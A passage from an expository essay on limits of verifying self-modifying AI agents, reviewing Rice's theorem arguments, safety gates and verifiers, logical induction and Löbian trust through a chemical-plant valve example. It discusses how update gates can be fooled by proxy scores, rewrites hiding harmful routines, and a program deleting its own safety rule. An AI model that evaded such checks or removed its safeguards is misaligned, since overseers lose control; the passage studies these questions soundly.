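When an agent interacts with an environment, a time limit is not enough, so Moser and colleagues also assume finitely many actions and observations, a limit on computation at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The expected reward is then a finite sum, though it may be far too long to calculate. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories. If the rewards are arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always tell whether two expected rewards are equal. A gate can still approximate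 them and accept an update only when the gain clearly exceeds some fixed margin.

The preprint's three main theorems, on gates, searchers and searches with limits, come with proofs that Moser and colleagues wrote in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. The results on coin flips and interactive scores, and the following one about repeated updates, have only ordinary proofs.

### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

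Even a gate that judges the measured score perfectly can approve a series of harmful updates. Moser and colleagues construct an example with 2k tasks. The measured score counts the correct answers that arrive within the time limit, and the true score counts all correct answers, including late ones.

Take k = 5, so there are ten tasks. The original program solves all of them, but always just after the time limit. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and give up on another that it used to solve slowly:

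| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The example does not depend on self-reference or an adversary. A stricter gate that rejected any update that lost a task solved within the time limit would not help, because the program abandons only tasks that the gate already counts as failures. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

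The updates do harm only if late answers are worth something. If a pump controller must react within a second, an answer after two seconds may be useless, and the measured score is then the better guide. The example matters for work such as research, where a slow solution may be worth as much as a fast one.

### Whether safety survives the next update

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether one can tell in advance that an agent will still be safe after it modifies itself. The preprint represents self-modification as an update rule, a program that turns any program x into its next version. Its main theorem about updates is that, for certain update rules, no program can determine for every x whether x and its next version are both safe or both unsafe.

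The theorem assumes that what the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes. It also assumes that the update rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program which never outputs anything is unsafe and stays unsafe after the update. Under these assumptions, whether a program keeps its status as safe or unsafe depends only on what it computes. The silent program keeps its status and at least one safe program does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

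Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe after its next change. On this view, only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can be permanently certified as safe. Such systems are no longer general, so general AI and verifiably safe AI conflict.

The first step of this argument does not follow from the theorem. The theorem is about all programs, and the hard part may be finding out whether the current version is safe. This happens in the paper's example, where a program is "safe" if it answers on every input, and the update removes every answer except the one on input 0. No updated program is safe, so if we know the current version is safe, we can always predict correctly that the next one will not be.

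The step holds for some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and the next version answers input 0 with whatever the current version outputs on input 1. Then we can't infer from the current version's safety whether the next one is safe, and no program can predict this in every case.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers verifiers that test only finitely many inputs at each stage. If such a verifier accepts every program that passes its tests, there is a sequence of unsafe versions, all of which it accepts. Each version behaves safely on the inputs that the verifier will test and unsafely on all others. This is a weakness of testing, but a verifier can also read code. For example, it can check a short proof that a controller is safe on all inputs because it ignores its input and keeps every valve shut.

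A similar objection applies to Gumbau Mezquita's argument that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A program that checks proofs can be much simpler than the programs those proofs are about. Someone still has to trust the checker and its axioms, but this does not require another AI.

### Keeping to programs one can verify

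The critic of the Löbian obstacle replied that nobody has to judge every program, and the same reply applies to these results. *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, an internet forum question, asked how an agent could learn anything from another agent's code, or even its own. The answer was that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs but allows proofs about particular ones. For example, anyone can prove that a program that contains only "return 0" halts.

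Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the same reply to Rice's theorem in the paper that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced. A designer, or an agent designing its successor, can restrict itself to programs it can verify.

How much the agent loses under this restriction depends on the property. Suppose that the plant must never open valve 3. We can put any controller behind a filter that passes on every command except "open valve 3". T easily proves that the combination never opens the valve, whether or not the original controller was safe. The filter changes nothing if the controller was already safe, so every safe behaviour can be produced by a controller that T proves safe. With a filter that blocks every command that would flood the plant, the agent could even adopt the rewrite with the flooding routine and save the energy, without relying on Con(T).

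This also shows that an agent can keep changing without losing its certificate. If every version sends its commands through the same filter, one proof covers all of them, whatever else they compute. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem about updates does not apply to a suitably restricted update rule, but considers the restriction a loss of some capacity for self-improvement. The conflict is therefore between certification and unrestricted self-modification. The broader claim about general AI follows only if a general system must be free to make any change to itself.

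Filters work only if one can recognise a harmful command before carrying it out, which may require a good model of the plant. They also can't ensure that an agent is useful. Suppose T is sound, and we list all the programs that T proves will answer every input with a number. Another program takes an input n, runs the nth program on the list on n, and adds 1 to its answer. This program always answers, but it differs from the nth program on input n, so it differs from every program on the list. No program on the list can therefore replace it, and an agent that accepts only programs on the list gives up some useful behaviour.

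Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose a version of this restriction in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025, peer-reviewed, *Scientific Reports*). They agree that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They recommend building systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations and requiring each system to always reach a final state in finite time. An earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, 2024), also argued for architectures that ensure halting.

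Guaranteed halting is not enough if there are infinitely many possible inputs. For example, a controller could respond to task number n by running some program x for n steps and opening valve 3 if x has halted by then. This controller finishes every task, but it is safe if and only if x never halts. Therefore, no program can recognise all the safe controllers of this type. The proposal also needs verified parts or a finite set of inputs.

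Gumbau Mezquita objects that a complete check of one finite system does not carry over to all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't rule out proving a particular sentence, such as one stating that the filter works on hardware of any finite size. Gumbau Mezquita's stronger objection is that checking even one finite system can take impossibly long, as with chess, where one could in principle work through every position. A designer then has to choose a system whose structure permits a shorter proof.

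### Gates that estimate and gates that prove

In the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies a limit that does not come from undecidability. Scrivens compares two kinds of gate. A classifier predicts from certain features whether a change to a system's parameters is safe. A verifier accepts a change only if it can prove it safe. Scrivens requires that the gate's rates of accepting unsafe changes add up to a finite total over all steps, while its rates of accepting safe changes add up to infinity.

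A classifier must become stricter over time to keep the total risk finite, and if safe and unsafe changes can have the same features, it then also accepts fewer safe ones. If δ is its rate of accepting unsafe changes, its rate of accepting safe ones is at most C × δᵝ, for constants C and β, with β between 0 and 1. Scrivens proves that if δ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ at step n, for some p above 1, the acceptance rates for safe changes also have a finite total. The proof does not cover a δ that falls more slowly but still has a finite total, such as 1/(n ln² n).

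Another result applies to any finite number of steps. Scrivens calculates that over a million steps, with risks that add up to 1, a classifier can accept about 87 safe changes and a verifier about 500,000. The classifier's total depends heavily on how well the features separate safe from unsafe changes. It is about 87 when the separation is one standard deviation, but the same formula gives about 40,000 when it is three. The verifier's total is based on the assumption that it can prove the safety of half of all safe changes.

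The simplest verifier in the paper starts from parameters that are safe by a known margin. If there is a limit on how much a change in parameters can alter the system's behaviour, every sufficiently small change is safe. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, by changing 147,456 parameters added to the model. The verifier accepted 35.2% of the safe changes. Its guarantee against accepting unsafe ones depended on an estimate of how much such changes affect the model's behaviour, and Scrivens obtained a guarantee without such estimates only for up to 17,408 parameters. Unless someone verifies a new starting point, all accepted versions remain close to the original, which limits how much the system can improve.

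These results are compatible with those of Moser and colleagues. A gate that demands proof can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept infinitely many others. An agent can make steady progress with such a gate if it can find proofs for enough useful updates.

### Trust over a limited number of steps

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, require less than proof. Their preprint describes a program that reads its own code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, rates the result and outputs a modified successor. They use Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can tell whether a modification is an improvement, so their program rates only what happens within the limit. They treat the Löbian obstacle similarly, requiring only that the program have approximate trust in its successor over the same number of steps, rather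 than a proof that the successor reasons soundly.

Limiting the length of the simulation makes each rating a finite calculation, but it doesn't guarantee how the successor will behave after that limit. The example with ten tasks shows how losses beyond the limit can accumulate from one update to the next. A longer simulation detects more of these losses but takes more time.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a program able to rewrite all of its code cannot guarantee from within that it will keep a safety rule. They conclude that the rule must be stored where the program can't change it, and that people should oversee it. A program that can delete a rule won't necessarily do so. A gate could reject every update that alters the filter or the gate itself, but a single mistake in the gate could let an update remove both. In the chemical plant, it would be safer to run the filter on separate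 hardware between the agent and the valves, where no update to the agent can change it.

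## An agent that weighs probabilities instead of demanding proof

If T neither proves nor refutes that a rewrite is safe, a gate that requires proof rejects it, no matter how likely it is to be safe. An agent that weighs gains against losses can adopt a rewrite that is almost certainly safe and refuse one that is probably harmful.

Suppose that a rewrite gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, and that keeping the old code gains nothing. If p is the agent's probability that the rewrite is safe, the expected gain from adopting it is

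10p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,010p − 1,000.

The expected gain is positive when p exceeds 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. At p = 0.98, the agent expects to lose 10.2 by adopting the rewrite, so it keeps its old code. At p = 0.995, it expects to gain 4.95 and adopts the rewrite. If the loss from a flood were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, p would have to exceed about 0.99999.

The calculation does not involve proofs, so the agent makes its decision the same way whether the safety of the rewrite is provable, refutable or undecidable in T. It needs no separate fallback for when a proof search fails.

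Over many independent rewrites, the rule yields a net gain. If the agent adopts 200 rewrites at p = 0.995 and one of them is harmful, it gains 1,990 from the others and loses 1,000. But if all 200 contain a routine that floods the plant when it finds a contradiction in T, then either all of them are safe or none is, and the agent has in effect made a single bet 200 times as large.

### Where the probability comes from

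From trials, the agent can estimate the failure rate of a new pump controller, but not the probability of S, the sentence that the flooding routine never finds a contradiction in T.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply a number either, since it allows no uncertainty about what follows from the axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%, but the theory permits only 0 or 1. The theory permits any probability for an undecidable sentence that is consistent with the probabilities of related sentences.

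Mathematicians often estimate what they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies a common method of doing this, treating two events as independent until someone finds a connection between them. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)². This predicts about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows, so the method gives probability 1 to the unproved conjecture that there are infinitely many.

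The same method gives probability 1 to the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, which is false because one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues point out that these probabilities account only for chance and leave out the risk of having overlooked a connection. For an agent that needs p to exceed 0.990, that risk may be larger than the risk from chance.

The method goes wrong in the other direction if the agent applies it carelessly to the flooding routine. S is the statement that no string is a proof of 0 = 1. The strings are not independent, because if the axioms of T are true, that rules out all of them at once. If the agent instead gave each string an independent, fixed chance of being such a proof, S would have probability 0. Christiano and colleagues note that their simplest version of the method gives probability 0 to almost every claim about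 all numbers. An agent that used it would reject nearly every rewrite that has to behave well forever.

A good general method would have to recognise such reasons. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no method that has all six. They don't expect every valid argument to bring even a good method's estimate closer to the truth.

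### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues have an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence, although it is far too slow to use. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices. On each day n, the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence, and a share is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program lists the theorems of T, for example by adding on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

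A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day based on the prices. It must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value its holdings on a given day, we consider every way of labeling sentences true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems listed so far. Each labeling gives the holdings a value. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

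For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears on the list, every share is worth a dollar under every remaining valuation, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. The most it could ever have lost is what it spent before the theorem appeared.

The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any T, some program meets this condition. Each day, their algorithm gives budgets to a growing collection of traders, combines their orders into one, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, it does neither at some price in between.

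The condition also constrains the prices of sentences that T never proves or disproves. Suppose T proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for 5 dollars. Once T has proved "A or B", these shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining valuation.

### The limiting price of an undecidable sentence

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could exploit it by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The limit is 1 for theorems of T and 0 for sentences that T refutes.

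For an undecidable sentence such as S, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of S fell towards 0. A trader that starts with a dollar could spend 50 cents on shares when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on more when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. It would collect more and more shares without spending more than its dollar. Because T never refutes S, some valuation always counts S as true, and under that valuation the trader's wealth grows without limit. The trader would then exploit the agent, so the price cannot approach 0. The same argument, applied to shares in the negation of S, shows that the price cannot approach 1.

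The trader profits as long as T has not ruled out S, whether or not S is true, so the limit need not favour the truth. If T proves no false halting claims, S is true, but T also never refutes S's negation, so a bet against S never becomes a certain loss. Garrabrant and colleagues state that the limiting probability of a theory's consistency need not be high. They show that the limiting probability of an undecidable sentence differs from 0 and from 1 by at least a constant times 2⁻ᵏ, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. In the plant, one logical inductor might settle on 0.995 for S and adopt the rewrite, while another might settle on 0.9 and turn it down forever.

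An agent can mistakenly accept a harmful rewrite or refuse a harmless one, and the second mistake is more likely to last. If a rewrite does harm at some step, T proves that it does, so the probability that it is safe approaches 0, and an agent that keeps thinking eventually refuses it. If a rewrite is harmless but its safety is undecidable, more thinking may never correct the agent's refusal.

Undecidable sentences about usefulness are riskier, because they may be false. The stuck code described earlier completes its tasks only if T is inconsistent. T proves that either S is true or the stuck code completes every task, but not both, so the limiting probabilities of these two sentences add up to 1. An agent that settled on a probability of 0.005 for S would be 99.5% sure that the stuck code works, and no proof in T would ever correct that estimate.

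Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no algorithm can become certain of every true claim of the form "for every n, φ(n)" after seeing enough instances of it, if the algorithm's probabilities obey the laws of probability in the limit.

### Safe for thirty years

A logical inductor does much better when the claim covers only proofs up to a limited length. Let f be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T is consistent, the price on day n of "no contradiction in T has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The agent becomes confident without checking every string of that length or shorter, which might take far longer than n days. If the price stayed low, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying these sentences, since they always turn out to be true.

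An agent that assumed every theory to be consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well on this test. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a fast program lists one inconsistent theory after another, the probability the inductor assigns to "the nth theory on the list is consistent" approaches 0, even if the shortest proofs of a contradiction are extremely long. Similarly, if a supplier's rewrites all contained hidden timers and a fast program could generate the sequence of rewrites, an agent using a logical inductor would learn to expect harm from them.

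In the plant example, the agent should therefore use the probability of the sentence that determines the loss. If the plant will close in thirty years, the loss of 1,000 depends on whether the code floods the plant by then. The agent may be 99.9% sure that the code won't, but only 90% sure of S. It should then adopt the rewrite, although it would refuse if it used its probability of S.

These results describe the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long that is. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day from which the price of the sentence stays within that margin of 1 if T proves the sentence. Then we could find out whether T proves a given sentence by searching for a proof while also searching for a margin and a day, on or after the calculated one, when the price is outside that margin. If T doesn't prove the sentence, its price settles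 somewhere below 1, so one of the searches must succeed. But no program can determine in every case whether T proves a sentence, so the supposed program can't exist.

The condition doesn't restrict what the agent believes on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the agent would still meet the condition. So if the designers need a decision about the rewrite on day 23, the theorems guarantee nothing about that decision.

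### Trusting one's later beliefs

An agent that acts on proofs cannot assume in general that what its successor proves is true. The corresponding assumption for probabilities is that if the agent learns it will later give φ a probability above p, it should give φ a probability of at least p now. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. He did not prove that an agent that reasons with probabilities would approve its successors.

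The difference could come from a step in the proof of Löb's theorem, which repeatedly infers ψ from φ → ψ and φ. With probabilities, each inference can lose some confidence. An agent that is 90% sure of φ → ψ and 90% sure of φ may be only 80% sure of ψ. An agent that insists on certainty does not benefit from this loss, because it does not occur at probability 1.

Because of self-reference, an agent that weighs probabilities still cannot know all of its own probabilities exactly. Suppose it could, and consider a sentence L that is true if and only if the agent gives it a probability below 0.5. If the agent gives L a probability below 0.5, it knows that L is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives L a probability of 0.5 or more, it knows that L is false and should give it probability 0. In both cases, the probability the agent should give L contradicts the one it does give.

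In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system for this kind of reasoning in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Logicians had long known that a consistent theory cannot define truth for all its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox. Demski and colleagues describe the system as a way for probabilities to refer to themselves without contradiction, but note that no real computer could run it. The system also leads to a form of the procrastination paradox.

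A logical inductor is computable and can refer to its own prices. If L is the sentence "the price of L on day n is below 0.5", its price approaches 0.5 as n grows, so closely that no trader can predict on which side of 0.5 it will fall. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false. The stable response is to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

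An agent may have no reason to trust its later self even if it expects its future probability to be the same on average as its present one. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that is 50% sure of φ and expects its later self to find out whether φ is true and then become certain of the wrong answer. Its expected future probability for φ is therefore also 50%.

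Logical inductors have a stronger property. Roughly, if such an agent learns that it will later be more than 95% sure that a valve move is safe, it becomes at least 95% sure now, even if it had thought the move dangerous. This can't hold exactly for every sentence, because an agent that learned its later price for L would be 0.5 or higher should conclude that L is false. The theorem therefore uses a blurred threshold, which gives only partial weight to a later probability just above 95%.

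This result gives a probabilistic agent the kind of inference that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that relies on proof. But the result holds only in the long run, and only for the later prices of the same logical inductor. If a rewrite replaces the program that sets the prices, the agent has to judge the new program some other way. The result is also about beliefs, while the parent in the plant has to approve a successor that opens and closes valves.

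### Why an agent might leave its own code alone

Demski and colleagues directly study an agent's decision about whether to modify itself. They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self, and they look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has this trust. Such an agent does not need a proof that its later reasoning is sound.

Many agents have a reason to modify themselves. Suppose that Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, committing to pay is worth 45 dollars on average. Once an ordinary maximiser sees heads, paying would only lose it 10 dollars, so it refuses. If it could foresee this situation, it would want to change its code in advance so that it would pay.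 An agent that follows updateless decision theory already chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to, so it doesn't need to change its code.

The theorems rely on the idea of an *effective policy*. A policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might make, and some actions modify the policy itself. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. For example, suppose the agent's policy is to leave valve 3 open at the July inspection, but also to install a patch in January that will make it close the valve in July. Under the effective policy, the agent takes the same outward steps in January but leaves its policy unchanged, and it closes the valve in July.

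Demski and colleagues then assume fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Expected utility can depend on what the agent does, but not on how it comes to do it. For instance, an agent can't lose utility just for being written in C++ instead of Python. Without some such assumption, no theorem would be possible, because self-modification could itself add utility, whatever the agent did afterward.

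The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none, and by fairness the two are worth exactly the same. So the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, though it may be indifferent.

Fairness excludes most of the rewrites an engineer would want. A successor that searches for proofs faster, or uses less electricity to reach the same decisions, may have the same effective policy as its parent and still be worth more. The theorem covers only changes in what the agent does, and it assumes the agent has already found the best policy without using any resources. It also measures utility by the agent's own beliefs, so an agent wrongly convinced that valve 3 is safe to open has no more reason to modify itself than one that knows it isn't.

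Demski and colleagues themselves find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. The agent makes only one choice, so it never has to trust a later decision when making an earlier one, whereas the Vingean principle requires an agent to trust decisions it cannot yet predict.

### Choosing one action at a time

An agent that chooses each action separately can have good reason to modify itself. In one example, an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions. On the second, it knows that it has already chosen once but remembers nothing else about the first. It earns 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice. An agent with such expectations can end up with 5 dollars, when it could earn 10 by forcing itself to press green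 both times.

One way to exclude such cases is to assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good by itself. Together with fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

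Their main theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons. Each self-modification may change only one response to one other observation, and it may not force a further self-modification. The argument can then compare installing the January patch with leaving the code alone:

1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, installing the patch is worth as much as pretending to install it, given that the agent will close valve 3 in July anyway.
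2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions the agent could take in January and July without modifying itself in January.
3. The agent assumes that if it leaves the July choice to its own maximising, the result will be worth at least as much as that best pair.
4. It is certain that it will in fact choose by maximising in July, and that the action which then looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. The value in step 3 is therefore simply what it expects from the best January action that leaves its code alone.

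So the patch is never strictly better. The agent only needs to know how it will decide in July, not what it will do.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which they consider almost a violation of the Vingean principle. If the January agent suspects that the July decision will be rushed and poor, the assumption fails and the patch may well be worth installing.

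They also consider the limits on self-modification severe. They expect to be able to relax these limits but not remove them entirely, at least for agents that learn from experience, because such an agent could never observe the full consequences of a change that altered its responses forever. They present all these results as mathematical sketches.

### Adding uncertainty about mathematics

The agent in these theorems is uncertain about the world, but it calculates its expected utilities without error or delay. An agent that faces an undecidable sentence also needs probabilities for mathematical claims, and Demski and colleagues propose to start from logical induction. But updateless decision theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and the early probabilities of a logical inductor can be almost anything. An agent that commits to a policy based on them could accept the flooding routine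 because of an arbitrary number.

In another version of the coin example, Omega uses a biased coin and first lets the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega takes these flips into account when it predicts the agent, the agent should too, and should pay only if it estimates the chance of heads at less than 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat what it learns by thinking in the same way, and to use it unless there is a good reason not to.

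It is unclear what corresponds to a practice flip when the agent has only thought for longer. One answer is to count the agent's complete list of probabilities as an observation. But a sentence stating tomorrow's list is much longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to assign probabilities to these long sentences, so that each day's change in probabilities becomes an ordinary update on new evidence. Demski and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete, because an agent could satisfy its rules while being certain that its probabilities will never change. They conjecture that the proposal, with further conditions, would let an agent that chooses one action at a time trust its later decisions.
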